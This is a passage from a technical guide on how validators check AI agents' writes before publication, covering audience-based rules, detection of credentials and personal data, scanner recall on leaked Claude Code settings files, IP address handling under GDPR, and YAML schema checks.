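A validator that checks every write must still apply the right rules to each one. Many tools choose the rules by the folder or repository where the file is stored. The essay *For AI disclosure guards, the secret isn't the name. It's the approval* describes how this failed for one person who works with agents every day. His first guard blocked the names of employers and clients. When he audited it, he found that the scan for sensitive patterns was switched off in the repositories that build his websites. His biography on those sites names his employers, so the guard would have flagged it every time. The repositories were private, but everything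 he merged into them was published immediately on the open internet.

The opposite mistake is possible too. His open-source projects are in public repositories, and a client's name has no place there, even in a code comment. He now sorts writes by who will be able to read them:

- Personal notes that nobody else reads get a scan for credentials only.
- Pages that he publishes about himself get the full scan, except for names on a list of facts he has already made public. Each entry must cite the page where he published it.
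- Everything else that faces the public, and all client work, gets the strictest rules, which block even the listed names.

If the guard can't tell where a write belongs, it applies the strictest rules, and if the list is missing, it blocks the write. This is one person's account of his own system, and he gives no figures for what it catches. Still, the argument holds for the shop, because making the status page's repository private would hide the source files, but customers would still see the same note and email address on the page.

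Even a rule that considers the audience can miss some of the places that audience reads. Magpie bars the catalogue number of a security flaw from the title or description of a public pull request, since the number could reveal the flaw before a fix is out. The rule doesn't cover comments, although the same people can read them.

A hook on a file edit often can't determine the audience, because the path it receives doesn't show where the file will end up. Somebody has to maintain a list of where each folder's files go. A publishing job has the destination in its request, but it still needs a record of who can read what is there. The audience can also grow after the check has run, as it did when developers packaged Claude Code's private settings file and published it on npm. A check during the original edit would have correctly treated that file as private, so the file needs another check,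 under the stricter rules, when it moves.

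## How does a validator find personal data and credentials, and how much does it find?

After determining who will read a write, a validator still has to detect the private data in it. Some of that data has a fixed format set by a card company or software provider, but a password or a person's name can look like any other word. Most tools therefore combine several methods, which fail in different ways.

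### Fixed formats

The simplest method is a pattern, which programmers usually write as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text. This one describes most email addresses:

```
[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}
```

A validator's email pattern matches a run of letters, digits and a few symbols, then an @, then a domain that ends in a dot and at least two letters. It finds `lena.hartwig@example.com` anywhere in an incident note. It also matches `git@github.com`, which appears in many Git commands and isn't anybody's mailbox.

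A small change to the text can keep the pattern from matching an email address. The pattern misses "lena.hartwig at example.com", and it would also miss the address after a cleaning step like GitHub's, which may put a space after the @. A leak check should therefore run before any step that rewrites the text.

Patterns work especially well for access tokens, because many providers start their tokens with a fixed prefix. The sample token in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* begins with `glpat-`, so a validator can search for that prefix followed by a long enough run of letters and digits. This search would also flag GitLab's sample, which is a dummy that grants no access. The validator would miss tokens from any provider whose format isn't in its rules.

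### Checksums

A pattern for card numbers, such as "sixteen digits, perhaps with spaces", also matches order numbers and tracking codes. Card numbers have a built-in test that removes most of these false matches. The last digit is a check digit, which the card company calculates from the others with a method called the Luhn algorithm. To check the number in the incident note, 4111 1111 1111 1111, a validator does the following:

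1. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit. This turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, it subtracts 9. That doesn't happen here.
3. It adds everything up: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.

The number passes because 30 is divisible by 10. Changing the last digit to 2 would make the sum 31, and the number would fail.

One in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the checksum test, because for any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the sum to a multiple of 10. If the shop's agent pastes a log with 200 random order numbers of that length into a note, about 20 of them will look like valid card numbers. The test number in the note also passes, so the shop has to put it on an allowlist.

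Other identifiers have stronger checks. An international bank account number (IBAN) has two check digits, and a validator tests the number by dividing it by 97 and checking the remainder. Only about one in 97 random candidates passes.

### Nearby words

Many private numbers have neither a prefix nor a checksum. A nine-digit number could be a passport number, an order number or the size of a file in bytes. A validator can use the surrounding words to judge which is most likely. It might give every nine-digit number a low score, raise the score if "passport" appears within a few words, and flag the number only if its score exceeds a threshold.

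The incident note contains the date of the outage, which is harmless, but a date of birth in the same format would be personal data. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which presents a privacy tool of that name, compares it with Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for finding personal data. Presidio's precision on dates of birth was 50.78%, because its date recogniser flags dates of every kind. SurrogateShield's patterns match a date only when the context suggests a birth date. In another comparison, *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Presidio failed to distinguish "Black Friday" from a sensitive date.

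Context words don't help when they are too far from the number they describe. In a long table, the heading "Passport number" may be hundreds of lines above the number. A validator with only English context words also won't recognize "Reisepass" (passport) in a German customer's message. Context words can also raise the score of a harmless number, such as the ticket number in "We never ask for your passport. Your ticket is 512345678."

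### Randomness

Keys and tokens are often long random strings, so a validator can search for randomness even if it doesn't know the provider's format. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here, p is the share of the string made up by one character, and the sum runs over each distinct character in the string. The result, in bits per character, is higher when the string uses many different characters about equally often.

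The word "password" has eight characters, two of which are s. Each of the other six letters has a share of 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, or 2.25 bits together. The letter s has a share of 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits. The total is 2.75 bits per character, so the test would not flag the word at a threshold of, say, 3.5 bits.

The test should ignore the ordinary word "password", but many people use ordinary words as passwords, and it misses those too. It also misses stronger passwords if they are short. A string of eight different characters scores exactly 3 bits, so `K7#qv9!T` scores barely more than "password". A string needs at least 12 different characters to exceed 3.5 bits, so no password of 11 characters or fewer can trigger the test.

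The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so `abcdefghijklmnop` scores 4 bits, the same as a random string of sixteen different characters. Harmless strings can score highly too. Git identifies each commit by 40 characters that look random and usually score about 3.7 bits, so a rule based on randomness alone would flag a note that includes a commit identifier. Randomness therefore works better as a second condition, for example on a string that follows the word "token", than as a rule of its own.

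### Known private values

A team can give the validator a list of known values to protect, such as its passwords, its customers' email addresses or its clients' names, and the validator searches each write for those exact values. This finds even a password like "sunflower", which has no special format and little randomness.

With a list, the validator finds only the values on it, so the team has to add every new customer and every changed password. The validator also misses a listed value that appears in a different form. For example, a program may convert a username and password into Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, before it sends them in a web request. If the agent copies that request into a note, anyone can decode the password, but an exact search for "sunflower" won't find it. The team can add the encoded form to the list, and the validator can ignore spaces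 and capitals when it compares phone numbers or names.

Common words cause the opposite problem, false positives. If a shop's database password were "sunflower", the validator would stop its agent from writing about sunflowers. The best fix is a password that isn't a common word, but the shop can't do the same for a customer called Mark May, whose names are also ordinary words.

The list is sensitive because it collects in one place everything the team wants to hide. Instead of the values themselves, a team can store a fingerprint of each one, which is a string calculated from the value that can't simply be reversed. The validator then calculates fingerprints for the pieces of each write and compares them with the stored ones. This protects long random keys well, but someone who steals the list can still recover phone numbers by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number and seeing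 which ones match.

### Names and street addresses

People's names are hard for a computer to find. A pattern for two capitalised words in a row would match Lena Hartwig, but also Payment Server and Black Friday. It would miss "lena" in a chat message, and it wouldn't work in languages without capital letters. A list of first names doesn't solve this, because Grant, Rose and Will are also ordinary English words.

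Street addresses are also hard to find with patterns because their format varies. The house number usually comes before the street name in an English address, but it comes after the name in a German one. Some houses have a name and no number. A description such as "the flat above the bakery on Mill Road" may identify a home without matching any address pattern.

To find names, places and organisations, tools use a named-entity recogniser, a model trained on text in which people have labelled examples of each. The model learns from the surrounding words as well as the names themselves, so it can recognise a surname that wasn't in its training text. In "Questions to Lena Hartwig", for example, the words "Questions to" suggest that a person's name follows. Presidio combines a recogniser from spaCy, a free software library for analysing text, with its own patterns.

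A trained recogniser's internal values stay fixed after training, so the same version normally gives the same result on the same text. But it learned its rule from examples, and a developer can't read that rule to predict whether it will flag a particular name. A new version may miss a name that the old one caught, so a team that uses a trained recogniser should stay on a fixed version and rerun its tests before updating.

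### How two scanners did on Claude Code's settings files

A search by Apiiro gives a rare measurement of secret scanners on real leaks. From 1 to 3 November 2026, Apiiro searched public GitHub for the settings file in which Claude Code saves approved commands. According to iTnews, it found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, and 1,122 of the copies, or about one in 93, contained at least one real secret.

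Those 1,122 files held 1,379 different secrets. More than a third gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. The files also held 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. One password was for the owner account of a medical-records app's database.

Apiiro also searched older versions of the file, a related settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. These searches raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Accounts of the study sometimes mix up the figures. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, but that is the number of current files containing them. The additional 1,160 it mentions are the difference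 between 1,379 and 2,539.

The test of the scanners covers only the 1,122 current files. Apiiro tried two widely used free scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog:

| | Files flagged, out of 1,122 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| gitleaks | 564 | 50% |
| TruffleHog | 643 | 57% |
| At least one of the two | 907 | 81% |

The last row follows from the 215 files that both scanners missed. Running both scanners catches 343 more files than gitleaks alone and 264 more than TruffleHog alone.

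Combining two scanners helps most when they miss different files. Gitleaks missed 49.7% of the files and TruffleHog missed 42.7%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 21.2% of the files (0.497 × 0.427), or about 238. Both actually missed slightly fewer, 215. This is a little surprising, since one would expect a password that is hard for one scanner to detect to be hard for the other too. The scanners' rules seem to differ enough to offset this. A third scanner of the same type might add much less, because the first two would already have caught the easier files.

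These figures count files, and a scanner gets credit for a file even if it misses a second secret in it. This doesn't matter for a validator that blocks the whole file. For a validator that redacts only what it finds, recall per secret would matter more, and it could be lower. We also can't calculate the scanners' precision from these figures, because they leave out whatever the scanners flagged in the 103,063 files without a known secret.

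#### Why passwords in commands escape

Many of the secrets in these files were passwords that somebody had typed into a command. Suppose the shop's agent connects to a database like this:

```
PGPASSWORD=sunflower psql -h db.example.com
```

The password has no provider's prefix and has only 3.17 bits of entropy per character. Apiiro, quoted by Cybernews, calls such a password "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line" and says both scanners mostly let these through. TechTalks reports that Lakera gave a similar explanation for its earlier findings on npm.

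A rule based on context could find "sunflower", because whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=` should be a password. But someone has to write a separate rule for each program, since `-p` introduces a password in `mysql -psunflower` and a port number in `ssh -p 2222`. The `PGPASSWORD=` rule also has to allow `PGPASSWORD=$DB_PASSWORD`, which only names the variable that holds the password, as Apiiro recommends.

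#### Recall relative to what Apiiro found

Nobody knows how many secrets the 104,185 files contain. According to Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, Apiiro counted a key in a known provider's format or a password next to a public host, if an AI reviewer also accepted it. A password for a server on a private network may not have counted. If the scanners also missed most of the secrets that Apiiro missed, their true recall is below the figures in the table.

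The number of real secrets the scanners missed could also be lower than reported. Apiiro didn't test whether any of the secrets worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key was live. The AI reviewer may have accepted some made-up passwords from tutorials, which the scanners were right to ignore. Apiiro sells application security, so it benefits from a result that makes free scanners look insufficient.

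The number of credentials found depends heavily on the search method. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), GitGuardian separately found 31,088 different credentials in copies of this file that developers had uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026. Of these, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. GitGuardian counted everything that had appeared on GitHub during that time, while Apiiro searched what was still public in early November. The gap between 31,088 and Apiiro's 2,539 makes it hard to treat Apiiro's list as complete, but it doesn't measure how much Apiiro missed, because the two searches covered different material.

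GitGuardian also found that the monthly number fell from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. It doesn't know why and considers that a question for Anthropic.

#### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code "has not done secret scrubbing" in the past because many good tools for it exist. He said the team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. It planned to try basic secret scanning and to try to make auto mode, which spares developers from keeping lists of permitted commands, catch commands that contain secrets. Cherny agreed when a reader pointed out that auto mode could expose secrets in the same way.

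Cherny also argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them. When Claude Code creates a settings file, it configures Git to ignore it. But it stores this rule only in the developer's personal Git settings on that machine. The rule doesn't cover copies of the project on other computers or files that Git already tracks.

Most of the evidence contradicts Cherny on who wrote the files. In all of the roughly 3,000 occurrences GitGuardian examined, the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that Claude Code's permission prompt produces. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to Claude Code rather than to the models. It is less clear who committed the files. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file. In the rest, developers may well have committed the file themselves.

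Cherny recommends turning on GitHub's secret scanning whichever agent a developer uses. This is sensible, but scanners that rely on known formats can miss secrets, as gitleaks and TruffleHog show.

#### Combining different kinds of check

For this particular leak, GitLab recommends adding a check that doesn't read the content at all. On its paid plans, an administrator can enter this pattern for forbidden file names:

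```
(^|/)\.claude/settings\.local\.json$
```

GitLab then refuses any push that adds the file, in any folder. If every repository had used such a rule, it would have blocked all 104,185 copies, including the 215 that both scanners missed. About 99% of the copies contained no secret that Apiiro recognised, but blocking them would have done little harm because the file has no use in a public repository. The rule checks only newly added files, so the team has to remove existing copies first. Otherwise, passwords can still be added to a copy that Git already tracks. GitLab also recommends scanning the content of every push for tokens, since they can appear in any file.

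Teams also combine scanners by giving them different jobs. QDash, a software project, describes in *Credential Scanning* how it runs gitleaks before each commit to block anything that matches a pattern. After a push, it runs TruffleHog over the Git history and reports only verified secrets, which TruffleHog has confirmed by trying them. This avoids alarms about dummy tokens. However, the verdict depends on an outside service and may change when someone revokes the key, so the check is no longer deterministic. TruffleHog also can't verify a password for a database that it can't reach.

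### Benchmarks for personal data

For personal data, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, collections of text in which people or programs have marked the private parts. Many of them give a detector's result as a single number, the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. *PIIBench* (2026), which merges several older collections, includes a recogniser for financial text with a precision of 69.9%, a recall of 2.1% and an F1 of 0.04. A validator that flagged nearly everything could have the same F1 but cause very different problems. Separate figures for precision and recall are therefore more useful.

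*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared rules, trained recognisers and general language models on the same text. The researchers had a language model write 13,427 records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal data, and ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. Their most sensitive category includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | How it works | F1, all data | Recall, most sensitive data |
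|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | patterns and spaCy's recogniser | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | trained recogniser for many languages | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | model trained to label personal data | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | general language model with instructions | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general language model with instructions | 0.636 | 77% |

The gap in the last column makes sense, because a person's religion or illness has no format for a pattern to match. Presidio's low score partly reflects its limited coverage, since it found almost nothing for many of the 51 types. A team that only needs to find email addresses and card numbers shouldn't expect to miss 93% of them. The Privacy Filter's 57% also overstates its performance, because much of this recall comes from broad labels for identity and account numbers, and it still has trouble with religion.

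Presidio was also weak on partial data, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. It found 2% of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Vats and colleagues also expect a detector to find masked data, such as "[NAME]". For a validator that checks writes before publication, missing masked data is an advantage, because someone has already removed the name.

Two people checked a sample of the records and agreed with about 99% of the data-type labels. They disagreed more often about how sensitive an item was, so the last column is less certain than the one before it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are not current models, and newer ones may find more.

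#### Results by type of data

*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested spaCy, Presidio and the language model Qwen, first on familiar text and then on text of a different kind. Together with PIIBench and SurrogateShield, it shows how unevenly the standard tools perform:

| Type of data | Tool | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security numbers | Presidio | recall 100% | *Mind the Gap* |
| People's names, unfamiliar text | spaCy | recall 95.1% | *Mind the Gap* |
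| Dates of birth | Presidio | precision 50.78% | *SurrogateShield* |
| Places (525 examples) | Presidio | F1 0.31 | *PIIBench* |
| Dates of all kinds (151 examples) | Presidio | F1 0.13 | *PIIBench* |
| Card numbers (23 examples) | Presidio | recall 0% | *PIIBench* |

Presidio finds data in fixed formats well, as expected, except for the card numbers. This may be because it applies the Luhn checksum test, which most of the 23 numbers would fail if they were made up at random. But the chance that all 23 would fail is 0.9²³, or about 9%, so the test may not be the whole reason. PIIBench also gives credit only when a detector marks exactly the right characters. Twenty-three examples are too few to show that Presidio can't find real card numbers. It would be worth testing a validator on card numbers with valid check digits.

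All the tools detect places poorly. Places had the best results of any type in PIIBench, but their F1 was only 0.31. In *Mind the Gap*, recall for places fell sharply for all three tools on unfamiliar text.

Unfamiliar text also lowered overall recall. Qwen's recall fell from 91.7% to 78.7%, while its precision hardly changed, from 92.5% to 92.0%. Presidio and spaCy showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. People who review a validator's flags might not notice that it was missing more, because the share of false alarms would stay about the same.

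#### The same tool on different text

Presidio's precision was about 75% in *Mind the Gap* but only about 25% in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), meaning about three out of four flags were wrong. The text in the second paper came from maths lessons, which are full of numbers that can look like dates or identifiers. Presidio's recall on this text was around 75%. Redacting the wrongly flagged text could make an exercise unsolvable.

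Language models reached a similar recall in that test with far fewer false positives. The best instructions told the model what mathematics each part of the conversation was about, which reduced false positives by up to 90%. Like maths lessons, an agent's incident notes are full of times, version numbers and measurements. A team has to test Presidio on its own notes to know how well it would work on them.

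Comparisons also depend on how readily each detector flags text. Most trained detectors give a score, and lowering the threshold increases both recall and false alarms. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore sets every detector to the same false-positive rate, 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing their recall. The researchers' own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with models from NVIDIA, Fastino and OpenAI.

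That is a fairer method than comparing F1 scores, but the researchers who built the detector also chose the labels. SurrogateShield's developers also tested their own tool, measuring an F1 of 98.71% on 1,124 queries for the 11 types it shares with Presidio. Both results need independent confirmation.

General language models can score well on easier material. In *PII-Bench* (2025), the best models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, reached F1 scores of around 0.9 when they only had to find and classify personal data. GPT-4o's best score was 0.77 in a test where it also had to decide which data was irrelevant to a user's question and should be masked. The shop's validator must make a similar decision about Lena Hartwig's email address, which it can find easily with a pattern but should let through if she is the press contact.

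## How does a validator judge network addresses?

A pattern can match the server address in the incident note, 10.20.30.40, as easily as Lena Hartwig's email address, but a match doesn't show whether publishing the server address would do harm.

An IP address is a number that a network gives to a device so that other devices can send data to it. In IPv4, the older system, an address is written as four numbers from 0 to 255, separated by dots. IPv6, the newer system, allows far more addresses. They are written as groups of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) separated by colons, such as `2001:db8::1`.

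Publishing an IP address can matter for several reasons:

- **It may lead to a person.** If the agent copies a customer's address from the shop's web log, the customer's internet provider may be able to look up who was using it at that moment.
- **It may lead to a server.** Anyone can look up the address of the shop's website, but a database or an administration page may have an address that the shop never meant to advertise.
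- **It may describe an internal network.** A collection of addresses like 10.20.30.40 shows how the shop has arranged its machines, which would help someone who had already broken in.

Many IP addresses do none of this. A validator therefore has to recognise an address first and then judge it separately.

### Recognising an address

A simple pattern for IPv4 looks for four groups of up to three digits:

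```
[0-9]{1,3}(\.[0-9]{1,3}){3}
```

A search for four numbers separated by dots finds the address 10.20.30.40, but it also finds 999.1.2.3 and the version number in "We updated the payment module to version 4.2.1.0". A parser, a program that reads text according to the rules of a format, rejects 999.1.2.3 because 999 is too large for an address. It accepts 4.2.1.0, because that is also a valid public address. Only the surrounding words can show which one is meant, so the validator has to look for "version" or a product's name nearby. If the note says just "We moved to 4.2.1.0", even a person might have to ask whether it's a version or an address.

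IPv6 has the opposite problem, because one address can have many spellings. These three lines all contain the same address:

```
2001:db8::1
2001:DB8:0:0:0:0:0:1
2001:0db8:0000:0000:0000:0000:0000:0001
```

The same IPv6 address can be written in several ways, because a writer may use capitals, drop the zeros at the start of a group and replace one run of zero groups with a double colon. If the list of private values holds only one spelling, an exact search misses the others. An IPv4 address can also be written in IPv6 form. For example, 10.20.30.40 appears in some server logs as `::ffff:10.20.30.40`, and the same address in hexadecimal is `::ffff:a14:1e28`, which no IPv4 pattern would find.

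Program code can cause false alarms too. In C++ or Rust, `face::add` could refer to a function called "add" in a part of the program called "face". It is also a valid IPv6 address, since all its letters are hexadecimal digits.

A sounder procedure has five steps:

1. The validator extracts everything that might be an address, without being too strict. It separates the address from whatever is attached to it, such as the port number in `10.20.30.40:8443` or the full stop at the end of a sentence.
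2. It parses each candidate with a standard software library and sets aside those that aren't addresses.
3. It converts the rest to a standard form, so that all spellings of an address become the same. This includes turning `::ffff:a14:1e28` back into 10.20.30.40.
4. It looks up which range the address belongs to.
5. It applies the rule for that range and for the place where the agent wants to publish.

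The fourth step rules out `face::add`, because public IPv6 addresses currently all start with 2 or 3. The second step needs caution because programs interpret leading zeros differently. Some read `010.20.30.40` as 10.20.30.40, while others treat `010` as base 8 and read the address as 8.20.30.40. Strict parsers reject it. A validator that ignores everything its parser rejects would miss this spelling, so it should at least warn about candidates that are almost addresses.

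### Looking up the range

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. Several of these reserve ranges of addresses for a special purpose:

| Purpose | IPv4 | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Private networks | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 (RFC 1918) | fc00::/7 (RFC 4193) |
| Loopback, which leads back to the same computer | 127.0.0.0/8 (RFC 1122) | ::1 (RFC 4291) |
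| Examples in documentation | 192.0.2.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24, 203.0.113.0/24 (RFC 5737) | 2001:db8::/32 (RFC 3849), 3fff::/20 (RFC 9637) |

The number after the slash is the number of bits, counted from the left, that all addresses in the range share. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, eight for each of its four numbers. In 10.0.0.0/8, only the first number is fixed. In 172.16.0.0/12, the first number and the first four bits of the second are fixed, so the range runs from 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. A rule that treats every address starting with "172." as private would therefore misclassify 172.40.0.5, which is public.

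The table omits some ranges, such as 169.254.0.0/16, which Cotton and Vegoda's *Special Use IPv4 Addresses* (2010) lists for connections within a single local network. RFC 6890 has since replaced that list, and the ranges can still change. The documentation range 3fff::/20 was added to the official register only in July 2024, so a validator with an older list would wrongly classify addresses in that range as public.

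Software libraries can also use "private" in a broader sense. In Python's standard library, the property `is_private` is true for 10.20.30.40, 127.0.0.1 and 203.0.113.7 because none of them works across the public internet. A validator that blocks every address with this property would therefore block addresses reserved for examples, such as 203.0.113.7.

### Applying the rule for the destination

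Whether an address is acceptable can depend on where it will be published. escoffier-labs' *Content Guard* (2026), a small open-source validator, has separate rules for public code repositories and blog posts. Both sets block private IPv4 addresses. The repository rules only give a warning for loopback addresses, because installation instructions often have to mention them. The blog rules block them, on the grounds that marketing text has a higher risk of leaks and shouldn't expose internal addresses or ports.

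The strictness about loopback is hard to justify as protection against leaks, because 127.0.0.1 means "this computer" on every computer and so reveals nothing about the shop. A port number next to it might reveal which service is running, but a separate rule could check for that. A better reason to warn about loopback in an incident note is that a link to 127.0.0.1 won't work for the shop's customers. escoffier-labs doesn't report how often either set of rules is right.

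For the shop, the rules might look like this:

| Text in the write | What the validator can establish | In a public incident note | In a public setup guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10.20.30.40` | Private address | Warn, or block if the shop keeps its network layout confidential | Replace with a documentation address |
| `203.0.113.7` | Documentation address | Allow | Allow |
| `127.0.0.1` | Loopback address | Warn, since links to it won't work | Allow |
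| An ordinary public address | Public, but not whose it is | Block unless it is on the allowlist | Block unless it is on the allowlist |
| `4.2.1.0` | Version number or public address | Allow after "version" or a product's name, otherwise warn | The same |
| `db-01.internal` | Internal hostname | Redact | Replace with `db.example.com` |

The allowlist for public addresses would contain those the shop publishes deliberately and well-known ones such as 8.8.8.8, Google's public DNS server. GitHub's list of permitted link domains can't serve as this allowlist because it applies only to links, and an address in a log excerpt is usually plain text.

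A hostname is a machine's name, so it has no numerical range to look up. A validator can recognise a hostname ending in `.internal` as private, because the organisation that manages internet domain names has reserved that ending for private networks. Other companies may call a machine `payroll-old`, and a stranger could learn more from that name than from the machine's IP address. escoffier-labs lets each team add its own patterns for such names.

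### Replacing a real address with a documentation address

Suppose the shop's agent writes a guide to dividing traffic between two payment servers, and copies these lines from the real configuration:

```
server 10.20.30.40:8443;
server 10.20.30.41:8443;
```

If the validator replaces both addresses with "[redacted]", the two lines become identical, and the reader can no longer see that there are two servers. Documentation addresses keep the example readable:

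```
server 192.0.2.1:8443;
server 192.0.2.2:8443;
```

*IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation* (Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) sets out three blocks of addresses for use in documentation, which a validator can substitute for real addresses. The validator should give each real address the same replacement throughout the document. It should number the replacements in order of appearance rather than reuse part of the original, because changing 10.20.30.40 to 192.0.2.40 would publish a quarter of the real address.

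Each of the three IPv4 blocks has 256 addresses, so a guide can show machines on three separate networks. *Expanding the IPv6 Documentation Space* (Huston and Buraglio, 2024) added an IPv6 block 4,096 times as large as the previous one, so that examples can show realistic address plans for large networks.

Documentation addresses also protect other people's machines, which may receive traffic when readers copy an example command that contains a real public address. Huston and Buraglio advise network operators to drop any traffic to or from the new IPv6 documentation block on the public internet. According to the blog post *New IPv6 Documentation Prefix* (2025), there is now "absolutely no excuse" for using public IPv6 addresses in examples.

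Replacing the address works only in examples. In a configuration file that a program uses, the replacement would send the program to an address where no server responds. In the incident note, it would produce a false statement, because no server at 192.0.2.1 ran out of disk space. The agent should leave the address out of the note and write "the payment server" instead.

### When an IP address is personal data

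If the shop is in the European Union, an IP address in a note may also fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In the leading case, *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), Breyer sued Germany because federal websites stored their visitors' IP addresses. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered dynamic addresses, which change with each new connection. The websites recorded the address and time of each visit, but only the visitor's internet provider knew which customer had been using the address.

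German courts and scholars had disagreed about whether an address is personal data for everyone as soon as anybody can identify the person behind it, or only for those who can make the identification themselves without disproportionate effort. The CJEU ruled that a dynamic address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. It noted that such means seemed to exist in Germany, where an operator could turn to the authorities after a cyberattack, who could obtain the information from the provider.

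The ruling was about storing addresses. The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) is a more useful guide to publishing them. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code that only the Board could link to the name. The Court held that such data is not automatically personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the Board, but might not be for Deloitte if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters.

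In the same judgment, the Court confirmed that impersonal data can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who are reasonably likely to be able to identify the person. It is then personal data for the recipients and, indirectly, for the holder. Publishing a network address makes it available to everyone, including the internet provider that assigned it. A customer's network address and time of visit would therefore probably count as personal data in a public incident note, even if the shop could never find out the customer's name.

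The *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, support this reading. The EDPB gives an IP address as an example of a single piece of data that can identify someone. It also cites a case in which the Court asked what investigative journalists, who were among the intended readers of a press release, could work out from its text. The guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

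The law may also change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that their text keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds an article on when data with codes in place of names is personal. The privacy group noyb reads the text very differently. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that critics expect IP addresses to fall regularly outside the GDPR. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not settled its position in October. Even if the new article follows the 2025 judgment, as Lewis Silkin's lawyers expect, it may make little difference to publication, because readers of a public page include people who can identify the visitor.

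#### Why the digits can't settle it

A validator can rule out some addresses, such as loopback and documentation addresses, because they don't identify anyone. For most other addresses, whether they identify a person depends on facts that aren't in the address itself.

The validator would have to know whether a person or a server was using the address. A public address may belong to a data centre or a customer's home, and a dynamic one may move from one household to another overnight. Private addresses can also identify people. The address 10.20.30.40 belongs to the payment server, but 10.20.30.60 could be Lena Hartwig's laptop, which any colleague with the device list could trace to her. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) makes the same point about hardware identifiers, which can identify a device and, through it, its user.

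The validator would also need information about who could identify a person from the address, and how. The EDPB's list of factors includes the time and money needed, the available technology and any legal right to obtain further information. These factors differ between countries and change over time, so a fixed rule cannot derive them from the address.

The shop can still write a cautious rule that doesn't depend on the legal answer, such as blocking every public address that isn't on its allowlist. This will block some harmless server addresses, but an incident note rarely needs them. If the shop wants to publish an address that might be traced to a person, someone who knows where the address came from has to decide whether to allow it.

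## How does a validator tell that a write would break a file?

A validator can use the rules of YAML to check whether the incident note's header parses, without the outside knowledge needed to decide whether an IP address identifies a customer. But a file can follow the rules of its format and still be badly damaged, so a validator needs up to four checks, from weakest to strongest: the file parses, it matches its schema, its references and totals agree, and the write changes only what it should.

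### Repairing the note's header

A common Python library for YAML rejects `title: Outage: checkout unavailable` because of the second colon. It reports "mapping values are not allowed here", with the line and column. The message doesn't include the fix, so the agent has to work out that the header will parse once the title text is in quotation marks.

A file can parse without errors and still contain a wrong value. In an older version of YAML that many programs still use, `10:15` without quotation marks is the number 615, because YAML treats it as 10 × 60 + 15. If an agent writes a start time this way, the parser reports no error.

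A schema check can catch that mistake. Suppose the shop's schema requires a title, a date, a severity of `low`, `medium` or `high`, a start and end time as text, and the length of the outage as a whole number of minutes. The draft lacks the last three fields, so the validator rejects it and lists them. (The check is only as strict as the schema, and the one in GitHub's Safe Outputs requires only that an issue's body be text.) The agent takes the times from the note and submits this header:

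```
title: "Outage: checkout unavailable"
date: 2026-10-05
severity: high
start: "09:10"
end: "09:52"
minutes: 52
```

This matches the schema, but the outage lasted 42 minutes. JSON Schema, the usual language for such descriptions, can't subtract one field from another, so the shop has to write a few lines of its own code to check this. Programmers use the term "invariant" for a rule that must always hold. The same code could check references, for example by looking up an affected service's name in the shop's list of services.

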